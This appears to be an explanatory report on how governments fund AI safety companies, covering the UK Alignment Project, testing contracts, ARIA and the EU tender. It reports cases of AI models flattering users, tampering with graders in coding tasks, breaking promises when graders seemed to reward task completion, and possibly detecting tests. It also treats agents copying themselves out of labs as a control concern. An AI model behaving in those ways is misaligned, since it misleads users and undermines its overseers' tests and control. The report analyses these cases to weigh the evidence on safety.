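# Public funding of AI safety companies and whether they can show that their safety measures work

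## What alignment is and how public money reaches safety companies

Governments do some AI safety research in their own laboratories and pay outside organisations to do more. These include universities, charities and safety companies, meaning for-profit firms whose main product is research, testing or tools intended to make AI systems safer. A safety company might sell a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a set of tests, or a way of inspecting what goes on inside a model. Safety companies differ from frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models but also do safety research.

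Some of the public money funds work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI and funds outside research, defines alignment similarly and thinks today's training and control methods will probably be insufficient for future systems.

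A 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT service, is a well-documented example of an alignment failure. Developers shape a language model partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring process rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only as well as the ratings match what the developer wants. For the update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the ratings, but people sometimes click thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. The new version, released on 25 April, flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

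According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) generally looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the favourable results. None of the pre-launch tests specifically tracked flattery.

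Such a side effect can also spread beyond the setting where it was trained. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. As these mentions increased during training with the personality switched on, they increased at nearly the same relative rate with it switched off. Nobody was harmed, but the case matters to anyone buying a safety measure (anything done to a model or around it to reduce harm), because testing a model in the setting where developers changed it does not rule out side effects in other settings.

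### Three products under one name

Firms sell at least three different things as "AI safety": protection against misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with the system; reliability, which means avoiding mistakes when nobody intends harm; and alignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, treats a failure as misalignment rather than a mistake if the system "knows" that its action goes against the developer's intent. The paper uses "knows" very broadly, to include a bias the model has absorbed in training. For example, an AI agent is misaligned if it gives an answer it can itself identify as false, but it has made a mistake if it overloads a power line because it has no information about overdue maintenance.

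Testers have seen this distinction in practice. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models from several developers that got high marks on programming tasks by tampering with the scoring. METR then asked one of the models whether the tampering was what the user had intended, and on many tasks its answer was no.

Ordinary customers already pay for reliability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages the agency's reputation. In the model, a firm's cost per unit is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the penalty from imperfect training, n is the effective amount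 of safety-training data, and β is a positive number that sets how quickly the penalty shrinks. Adding data always lowers the cost, but by less each time. Because the agencies bear the losses from errors, they have reason to buy the data, and competition generally leads them to buy more than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

Companies also sell assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can rely on them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of that market, and the government calls the quality of what is sold "currently unclear".

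Protection against misuse also has paying customers, including frontier developers. According to OpenAI's 2025 description of its procedures, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches.

METR pointed out that developers have some commercial reason to stop AI models from cheating on programming tasks, because it annoys customers. Other alignment failures please customers, as the flattering GPT-4o did in its trial, or go unnoticed. Demand for alignment is therefore weakest where failures are hardest to see. A safety company's sales figures are weak evidence about alignment unless the company separates alignment sales from sales of reliability and misuse protection.

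### Why economists expect too little general safety research

One reason a government might step in is that AI can create externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that can produce intimate images of real people without their consent. The developer and the customer agree on a price that doesn't account for the harm to the victim. A company has less reason to spend money preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

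A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its supplier cannot easily withhold from people who have not paid. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the safety of AI systems as a public good and gives the example of training data that make models safer. If one developer pays to collect such data and its rivals benefit, each developer has a reason to wait for another to pay. That reason is weaker if customers choose products for their safety, because the developer that pays then recovers some of its money.

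Economists have long expected private firms to underinvest in research generally, because results are uncertain, rivals can copy them cheaply, and the more basic the research, the more of its value lies in what others later build on it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to exploratory AI safety research, which has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to competitors, and concludes that public grants "remain essential".

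Even for everyday errors, the market may lead AI providers, at the top of the supply chain, to invest too little in safety. In Tsoy's model, the provider pays for safety training before it bargains over fees, so it bears the whole cost but may recover only part of the gain. Suppose, for illustration, that the training costs £6 million, saves the provider's customers £10 million, and bargaining splits the saving evenly. The provider would recover only £5 million, so it would not do the training, even though the training would leave the provider and its customers £4 million better off in total. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, for which the shortfall should be larger because most of the victims would not be party to any contract.

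None of this proves that grants are the right remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also suggests requiring AI firms to buy insurance, which could lead insurers or the firms themselves to fund research jointly. A shortage of research may not be the main problem, either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

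Funding companies is also difficult because a safety method does the most good when every developer can use it, while a company makes money from knowledge by controlling who may use it, through patents, licences or secrecy. The more of a discovery's value the company captures, the fewer systems the discovery protects, so it matters who owns the result.

### The routes public money takes

A research grant pays for work whose outcome is uncertain. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025) sets out the terms of AISI's Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. Recipients own whatever they develop, and the funders get a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use it, which they can extend to others. This partly resolves the conflict over ownership, because a company can sell its invention and the state can still pass it on. Grants normally run from £50,000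 to £1 million, and the funders pay monthly in arrears against milestone reports. They accept papers, code, experiments, services or prototypes, followed by a final report. A team could meet all these terms even if its method turned out not to work. That is a sensible way to fund research, but it means there is good reason not to treat a completed grant as an endorsement of the method.

Under a service contract, the state orders a specific job, such as testing a particular model by a set date or building a monitoring tool, and receives the resulting report or tool. The contract determines who owns the work. The state can insist on ownership, or it can take a licence and let the supplier sell the same work elsewhere, which should lower the price. The contract can also include an acceptance test, if the buyer is able to write one.

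Milestone-based research programmes sit between the two. A public agency sets a technical goal, pays several teams in stages, and can drop those that fall behind. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is the best-known funder of this kind. The state gets demonstrated progress towards a target it chose, and the option to stop. The teams commonly keep their inventions. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets small firms, universities and non-profits own what they invent with federal research money, while the government keeps a licence to use it.

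In an equity investment, the state buys shares in the company, which give it a claim on the company's future value and perhaps voting rights or a board seat. The company owns its research and owes the state no particular result unless a side agreement requires one. A good financial return doesn't necessarily mean that AI has become safer, because the company may have earned it by selling reliability tools.

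Free computing time spares researchers the cost of running experiments on large models. The researchers normally own their findings, and the sponsor receives any reports or publications it required as a condition of access. Companies can be sponsors as well as governments. A UK government press release of July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, announced up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon for Alignment Project researchers, alongside venture capital from private investors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects most academics and non-profits to use subsidised computing for the public benefit, but warns that poorly supervised science funding in other fields has paid for unjustifiably risky work.

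### Who receives it

A recipient's legal form determines who can take money out of it and who can hold it to its stated purpose. Ordinary for-profit companies and public benefit corporations can both pay profits to the shareholders who own them, but a public benefit corporation also has a public purpose written into its charter. Delaware, where many American companies register, requires the directors of such a corporation to balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a government does not gain that right by buying from the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a safety company can become one too.

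A non-profit has no owners to pay and must spend any surplus on its purpose, though it may charge for its work. Under AISI's rules, non-profits include registered charities in Britain, 501(c)(3) organisations in the United States and their equivalents elsewhere. A university qualifies if it is eligible for its own country's main research funding. University researchers generally build careers by publishing, which spreads results, but a university can also turn a discovery into a spin-off company. The Alignment Project accepts applications from spin-offs.

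These categories affect who can get grants. The AI Security Institute told applicants that only some of the Alignment Project's funders would accept for-profit companies. Under British subsidy law, an organisation that sells goods or services on a market may also be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain grants over three financial years. That cap is less than a third of the largest standard grant. It depends on what an organisation does, so a research body that sells AI models can fall under it while a university doing fundamental research does not. A contract at a market price is a purchase, not a subsidy, so it is the easier way for an established company to get public money.

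### The buyer's question

Knowledge is hard to buy because the buyer cannot judge what a finding is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. Safety measures are even harder to buy, because the buyer may be unable to judge them even after delivery.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's good behaviour can depend on what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, appears to reward. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that pursues the intended goal, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, the researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader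 rewards finishing the task, and another on documents in which it rewards honesty. They then set a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise. The late-stage version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the documents about finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on those about honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. None of these versions had received safety training, so these are not results for a product on sale. A buyer who saw only the 9% result could not have told that the model's behaviour depended on what the grader appeared to reward.

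The UK government said in a press release that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. This assumes that public buyers can tell whether a company's safety measure works. To check reliability, a buyer can count errors in ordinary use. To check protection against misuse, it can hire people to attack the system. Shah and colleagues recommend giving these testers extra advantages, because a real attacker may try harder. Alignment is harder to check because it includes how a model behaves when nobody is watching, and the buyer has to judge this from tests in which the model is observed.

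## What governments have paid for

Britain's spending is the easiest to follow because its government publishes a notice for most sizeable contracts, giving the price, the supplier and usually a brief description of the work. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs contracts on its behalf. AISI has funded alignment mainly through research grants. Its contracts have mostly paid for tests of what malicious users could do with a model, or of how easily users can bypass the model's safeguards.

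### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, a large sum for the field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest philanthropic funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new backers had raised the project's total to £27 million by February 2026.

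Only part of this money is public. The backers include UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. But the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Amazon, Anthropic, philanthropies and investors, and gives an amount only for OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. Taxpayers therefore supplied at most £21.4 million, and probably less.

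AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 across eight countries, or about one in 13 applications. If the whole £27 million went to those 60, the average award was about £450,000.

AISI's *How to apply* describes a two-stage selection. Applicants first sent a short proposal, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to improve their plans with a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by AISI. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full applications. Each funder could also score them by its own criteria, which is a possible conflict of interest if the funder develops the kind of model under study. Most projects were to last six months to two years, with one year as the default.

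Even this fund pays for more than alignment. AISI's *Our priority research areas* includes both how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Researchers call the first problem control and the second alignment. A control project might build a monitor that blocks an AI agent from copying itself out of a laboratory's computers, while an alignment project would try to train an agent that would not attempt this. A funder may well want both, especially since control does not depend on the agent being aligned. Because the fund covers both, £27 million is an upper limit on what it spent on alignment itself.

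Some of the projects are far from producing anything a buyer could install. Ben Van Roy of Stanford University will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* also describes a project, led by the statistician John Duchi, on what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up clicks was this kind of problem.

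Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Two models might score equally well in training even if only one has learned the intended goal. The team's method, Energy Conserving Descent, is meant to reach solutions according to a known probability distribution. The team will test it at a larger scale and then see whether it can steer training towards the more complex, aligned solutions. The second step is what matters for safety, and it could fail even if the first succeeds.

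The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems after release. Part of their work is on memory. Developers can deliberately make an AI system forget things, which an employer cannot do with a human worker, and this may offer new ways to shape its behaviour.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. The system also tracks where its information came from, to help it separate fact from opinion. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

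The project most relevant to the difficulty a public buyer faces is at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany, where researchers are studying whether models can detect that they are being tested. A model that can might behave well only during the test. The ELLIS Institute (2026) said the grant would pay for five full-time researchers for two years.

AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers recipients grants, computing time and "investment from private funders to accelerate commercial alignment solutions". The investment could be worth more to a start-up than the grant, because a company cannot hire a permanent team on a single year's funding. But the funders' right to share the results may deter some investors, because rivals could use for free the method that the start-up is trying to sell.

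Start-ups could apply, but nearly all the recipients that AISI and the winning institutions have described are academics. Six awards went to Van Roy; Duchi; Silverstein and Ganguli; Bergemann and Morris; LawZero; and the ELLIS Institute. Two more went to researchers at Amii, a Canadian AI institute. None of these eight went to a company, but they are a small part of the 60 awards, and AISI picked three of them to show the portfolio's range, so they are weak evidence about how many companies won money.

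The government has not run a second round. In February 2026 it promised one for the summer, and in March AISI still expected to reopen applications then. By August AISI had updated its website to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run "further academic grant programs". If those programs are open only to academics, start-ups will have fewer ways to get funding. Safety research was still needed. In November AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

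AISI's smaller grant schemes have other aims. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, that offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on problems such as cyber-attacks, misuse and ways around safeguards. Only universities and non-profits can apply. An earlier scheme funded 20 projects on protecting infrastructure and services, such as hospitals and financial markets, from the effects of AI. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* gives a maximum of £200,000 per grant, so the scheme cost at most £4 million.

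### Contracts for testing

The earliest contract was awarded before AISI had that name. In September 2023, as the government prepared to host the first AI Safety Summit, it gave Faculty, a London AI company, £487,325 for two months of "AI safety research services". This was a direct award, made without a competition. The notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public register, gives "a unique capability Faculty have" as the reason, but does not specify the capability or what Faculty had to deliver.

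Pattern Labs, an American-registered security firm now called Irregular, won three contracts. The first, in early 2024, was another direct award. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024) gives a price of £195,434 for evaluating models' cyber abilities, analysing safeguards and advising AISI. In April the ministry amended the contract to run until the 25th and raised its value to £293,151 (DSIT, 2024). The increase is exactly 50%, the most that procurement law then allowed for several kinds of change to a running contract.

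The other two contracts both ran from September 2024 to June 2025, and their notices give much more detail. Under one, worth £459,875, Pattern Labs was to supply a research team to work on safeguards and meet weekly with an AISI researcher. DSIT (2024) listed what the team might produce: new attacks on frontier models, protections against those attacks, experiments to evaluate them, and sets of requests that a model ought to refuse, such as writing malicious code. If the team produced both attacks and protections, DSIT could at least test one against the other. But in the specification, DSIT asked for "a steady stream of relevant output" and set no level of protection that the defences had to reach.

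The last contract, for £459,000, was for tests of dangerous abilities. DSIT (2024) wanted a plan for a full set of evaluations covering abilities that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse "compared to non-AI baselines". The comparison matters because much harmful information is already easy to find. A model adds little danger by explaining a well-known hacking technique that any search engine would turn up, but a lot by taking a novice through an attack that would otherwise need a specialist. Pattern Labs had to design the tests and justify them as robust and comprehensive. This is a sensible requirement, although it leaves the supplier arguing for the quality of its own work.

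AISI has also paid a small British firm, Smarter Society, to find outside testers. From October 2024 to March 2025 the firm administered a fund for buying evaluations of dangerous abilities. AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run, and was also studying how models refuse harmful requests and how users get round those refusals. DSIT (2025) put the contract at £2.3 million, with a ceiling of £5.3 million, in a notice published almost a year after the award. The notice doesn't name the organisations that wrote the tests or separate Smarter Society's fee from any money it passed on. Hiring an intermediary may reach many small suppliers quickly, but it makes the spending harder to trace.

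The largest contract, worth £5 million, went to a non-profit, Rethink Priorities UK, in July 2025. It was for research and evaluations on how well models can attack computer systems and work for long periods without human direction. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. The final value was double the ministry's first estimate of £2.5 million. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%, so the choice depended on AISI's ability to judge a testing proposal before seeing any tests.

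Tests of autonomy are relevant to alignment because a model that cannot act for long on its own has less scope to pursue an unintended goal. But they measure what a model can do, and a model could be well behaved or misaligned whether it passes all of them or fails most of them.

In October 2025 DSIT paid SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, £63,542.92 to review AISI's risk assessment methods. This was the cheapest of the seven contracts and the only one for checking the government's own testing.

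### What a single bid shows

DSIT gave the same legal reason for contracting directly with Pattern Labs in 2024 and SaferAI in 2025, which was an absence of competition for technical reasons. British procurement law allows this when only one supplier can do the work and no reasonable substitute exists. *Justification* (2025), the SaferAI notice, repeats the phrase without explaining the technical reason. Both notices record one tender, as expected when a buyer approaches one supplier, so the count doesn't show how many others would have bid.

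The claim is easier to believe for the earlier contract. AISI was about three months old, and the work called for people who understood both hacking and the newest language models. A new buyer in a hurry may also not know what other suppliers exist. By the summer of 2025 the market for testing was larger, since 18 organisations competed for the evaluation partnership. Some may have been general consultancies with little relevant experience, and the notice does not give their scores, so they may not all have been capable of doing the work.

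SaferAI got its direct award three months after that competition closed. But reviewing a government body's risk assessments is a narrower job than running cyber tests, and a full competition might have cost the bidders more combined than the £63,500 contract was worth. A single-supplier award therefore shows how specialised the buyer thought the job was, but is a poor measure of the whole market.

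Direct awards can also shape later competitions. Pattern Labs finished its first contract on 25 April 2024, and bidding for its next two closed on 5 and 6 June. DSIT bought both through a dynamic purchasing system, a list of pre-approved suppliers from which a department can hold a short competition or buy directly. The notices do not specify which it did. If there was a competition, Pattern Labs entered it with nearly three months' experience of what AISI wanted. It may still have been the best choice, and continuity has some value in such specialised work, but rivals would have started at a disadvantage.

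The Rethink Priorities contract came through a similar list. The notice is headed "Award of a contract without prior publication of a call for competition", even though 18 organisations had bid, so counting uncontested awards by their headings alone would give the wrong number.

### British programmes outside AISI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body for high-risk research, has committed £59 million to a single programme, Safeguarded AI, according to its *Funded projects*. This is more than twice the Alignment Project's total. The programme relies on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a system will behave as required.

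Researchers using this method first write a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, including what is uncertain about them. They then write a specification of what counts as safe. For a power grid, the specification might set a maximum load for every line, and the world model would describe how demand and the weather affect that load. An AI system would then supply a controller to run the grid and a proof certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification in the modelled world. Checking a certificate takes far less work than finding one, so the buyer would not need to trust the AI that produced it.

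This is attractive to a public buyer because a certificate either passes the check or does not. The weak point is the world model, because a proof about a grid does not cover failures that the modellers left out. Nobody yet knows how to write a specification for something as loose as "do what the user intends", either. ARIA tries to reduce the risk from omissions by asking its theorists to over-approximate, or build models that allow for more possibilities than can really happen.

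The emphasis of ARIA's programme seems to have shifted from verifying AI systems to using AI to verify other systems. ARIA describes the theory projects as groundwork for specifications against which "Safeguarded AI systems will later be verified". It now says the whole programme aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery they run, which would make society harder to attack. Several of the theory projects have closed, and the only track open to new applicants is cybersecurity. Better-protected infrastructure would limit the damage a misaligned system could do, but it would not make the system aligned.

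Universities, including Oxford, Edinburgh, York and Birmingham, lead most of the theory projects, and independent researchers and small non-profit institutes lead others. As with the Alignment Project, fewer companies receive funding when the research is more basic.

The UK government buys shares in AI companies through its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which aims to help British firms grow and stay in the country. HM Treasury added £60 million to the fund in October 2026 (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Sovereign AI also runs a £180 million procurement programme that makes the state an early customer for start-ups and lets them keep their inventions. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the programme's first two contracts in December, and neither went to a safety company. Arondite, a defence firm,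 got £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between AI models from different suppliers. Doubleword got £2 million to make running AI models cheaper.

Doubleword's contract has a target that is easy to check. The company aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output over 18 months, and an accountant could work out whether it has. A safeguards contract could also have a target, such as the number of hours a skilled attacker needs to get past a filter, but DSIT's specification for Pattern Labs doesn't include one.

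The October package also gave AISI an extra £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, over four times the Alignment Project's total. The Treasury did not say how much would go to alignment or to outside suppliers. It gave more detail on protection against people who misuse AI. A biosecurity initiative gets £165 million, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models. Another £130 million goes to cyber defence, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity firms, which is the package's clearest offer of public money to companies.

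### The European Union, North America and Australia

The European Commission is buying help to enforce the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and must assess their risks. In 2025 the office prepared a €9.08 million tender for outside contractors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The tender is split into six lots, which different suppliers can win. Four cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and wider effects on society. A fifth covers loss of control, the risk closest to alignment. Contractors on these five lots are to run workshops on how harm could occur, build evaluation tools, draw up a standard procedure and reporting template for risk assessment, and monitor the risks afterwards. The sixth lot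 is for software that runs AI agents through many different tests.

AISI's contracts cover similar work, but the Commission can use its findings to decide whether a developer has complied with the law. The developer, which has far more money than the supplier and better access to the model, may then challenge the supplier's tests. One reason to hire contractors is a lack of staff. Kai Zenner, an adviser at the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act, has warned that regulators in the member states are short of money and are losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in industry. Contractors can fill that gap for a while, although they have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

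In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in the 2024 budget year, which is close to the value of the European tender. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute, which assesses AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). American research funding has followed a similar pattern to Britain's. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, announced $10.9 million in 2023 for university work on the safety of machine-learning systems, and Open Philanthropy provided part of the money. The defence agency DARPA has paid for work on protecting AI from inputs crafted to fool it, and in 2020 chose the chipmaker Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology to lead one of the teams. A military that uses AI to recognise vehicles needs such protection because an enemy could paint a tank so that the AI mistakes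 it for a bus.

Canada has joined the British alignment fund instead of setting up its own. CIFAR, a research organisation that runs the Canadian AI safety institute's research programme, committed $1 million. Four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Amii (2026) says that its two winning projects aim to make advanced AI more trustworthy and secure. Australia's AI safety institute joined the coalition in February 2026, but the British announcement gives no sum for it. Joining the fund is a cheap way for a small country to take part, since AISI already has a process for choosing projects.

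### The money by route and purpose

The table lists the main grants, contracts and budgets. Some figures are amounts awarded and others are ceilings or planned spending, so adding them would not give a meaningful total.

| Route | Funder or buyer | Recipient | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | AISI and partners, including companies | 60 projects, with universities and non-profits among them | £27m | Alignment and control |
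| Research grants | AISI | 20 projects | Up to £4m | Protecting infrastructure and services |
| Research grants | US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy | University teams | $10.9m | Safety of machine-learning systems |
| Research programme | ARIA | Mostly universities | £59m budget | Formal verification, now with a focus on critical systems |
| Direct award | UK government | Faculty | £487,325 | "AI safety research services" |
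| Direct award | DSIT | Pattern Labs | £293,151 | Cyber tests, safeguards and advice |
| Direct award | DSIT | SaferAI (non-profit) | £63,543 | Review of AISI's risk assessment |
| Purchase from approved list | DSIT | Pattern Labs, two contracts | £918,875 | Safeguards and tests for misuse |
| Purchase from approved list | DSIT | Smarter Society | £2.3m | Running a fund for outside tests |
| Competition within approved list | DSIT | Rethink Priorities UK (non-profit) | £5m | Cyber and autonomy tests |
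| Procurement programme | Sovereign AI | Arondite and Doubleword | £5.1m | Defence software and cheaper computing |
| Tender in six lots | European Commission | Outside contractors | €9.08m | Risk assessment under the AI Act |

Public funding for alignment in the strict sense was at most £27 million, through the Alignment Project. The true figure is lower because some of that money went to control and at least £5.6 million came from a frontier developer. ARIA's programme would add to the total only if formal verification counted as alignment, which is hard to justify given the programme's current aim.

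The seven British testing and research contracts come to about £9.1 million. Around £3.5 million went to Pattern Labs and Smarter Society for work on cyber and other dangerous abilities, misuse, and safeguards. The £5 million for Rethink Priorities is harder to classify because it covers both cyber-attacks, which are a form of misuse, and autonomy, which matters more for loss of control. None of the notices describes buying an alignment method, though Faculty's is too vague to rule that out.

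Safety companies received much less than these totals. Faculty sells many kinds of AI services, Smarter Society was hired as an administrator, and SaferAI and Rethink Priorities are non-profits. That leaves Pattern Labs, which received £1.2 million over about 17 months, all for testing, safeguards and advice.

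## The case for paying companies

People who want more safety companies, many of them founders or investors, mostly agree that markets price safety badly. They still think companies are worth building, because a company can raise more money than a charity, grow faster and get its work into systems that people already use. They also think the state has barely begun to buy from such companies.

### Capital, staff and customers

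A charity that works on alignment depends on a few large donors and has few others to ask if one of them changes priorities, whereas a company with a good business plan can go to another investor. Supporters point to the amount of venture capital (money that buys shares in young, fast-growing firms) now available for AI. Flapping Airplanes, an AI research start-up that isn't a safety company, raised $180 million in a single round, roughly five times the Alignment Project's total. This is weak evidence of what investors would pay for safety. Supporters accept that nobody knows how well safety products will sell, and say the way to find out is to try selling them.

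Investors can also tolerate failure. A fund that backs 30 start-ups may lose money on 25 and still do well if one of the others becomes very valuable. Alignment may need that tolerance, since most of the proposed ideas probably won't work. Founders are more exposed because each has only one company, so some supporters have suggested giving every founder a small stake in all the other companies.

Start-ups can also recruit their first employees by offering them shares, which charities cannot do. Eric, who co-founded the recruiting company RippleMatch and left it out of concern about catastrophic risk from AI, expects for-profit firms to attract people who would not otherwise work on the problem. He makes this case in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, written before GPT-5 existed. Other supporters add that founders and early staff who get rich can fund further safety work.

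Supporters argue that customers give a company an honest test of its work as well as money. Researchers who live on grants have to persuade grantmakers and colleagues that their work matters, and some do so for years without anyone using the results. A company that makes something useless runs out of money, and everyone can see that it has failed. Supporters consider this pressure an advantage even when it makes founders change their original plan, because that plan may have been bad.

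They also admit that a customer's opinion is only a stand-in for what the founder cares about. If a bank buys a tool to monitor its chatbot for embarrassing answers and later renews the contract, the founder learns that the tool catches those answers, but not whether it would detect an AI agent concealing what it was doing.

Paying companies can also help get safety methods used. A paper describing a better filter protects nobody until an engineer builds the filter into a product and keeps it working, which a company does because it wants to be paid. Supporters compare AI to card payments, where payment processors and card networks can check a transaction for fraud before the bank releases the money. A request to an AI model likewise passes through filters, routing software and logging tools, and a company can sell a safety check at each point. Governments also benefit, because a safety measure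 is much easier to require when firms can already buy it.

The obvious drawback of paying companies is secrecy, because a start-up may hope that a frontier developer will eventually buy it for its inventions, which gives it a reason not to publish them. Supporters reply that secret research is better than none, provided the company brings new people into the field instead of taking them from charities. They also cite Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seatbelt without paying. A public funder need not rely on such generosity, because it can ask for a licence, as the Alignment Project does.

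### How big the market is

Eric guessed that companies would eventually spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, based on what happens in finance and cyber security. The official British figures cover assurance, which only partly overlaps with the safety companies' market.

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counts 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market. Only 84 specialise in assurance, while 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms and 33 check AI that they use themselves. The specialists account for £360 million of the £1.01 billion that the market adds to the economy. A 2023 government study found just 17 specialists, but some of the increase may be due to differences in method. The 2024 figures remain the latest official ones, and the trade body techUK was still quoting the £1 billion total in June 2026.

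DSIT calculated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years. Ten months later, the UK government gave a figure of £18.8 billion for the same year, assuming that barriers to wider AI use come down. The gap between the two figures gives a fair idea of how uncertain they are. Supporters' favourite comparison is with cyber security, which is a much bigger industry. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) counts 2,603 firms with revenue of £14.7 billion.

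Most buyers of assurance want to protect their reputations, according to DSIT. Demand is strongest in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where firms are used to managing risk. When DSIT's contractors surveyed 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with performance testing but only 35% with red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. So a market exists and is probably growing, but it mostly serves customers worried about failures that their own clients would notice.

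UK officials do not expect the AI assurance market to pay for new methods without help. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists benefits that go to outsiders as one of the barriers to the market's growth. The government also describes incentives to invest in innovation as weak, and has responded with an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for tools that address the risks of highly capable systems.

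### Trust and the shortage of specialists

The British government backs the industry for economic reasons. It wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. As science secretary, Kendall (2026) said in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* that the government supports assurance firms because trust in AI and knowing that the tools are reliable are "absolutely critical to adoption". Computer Weekly reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has made the same case for alignment research.

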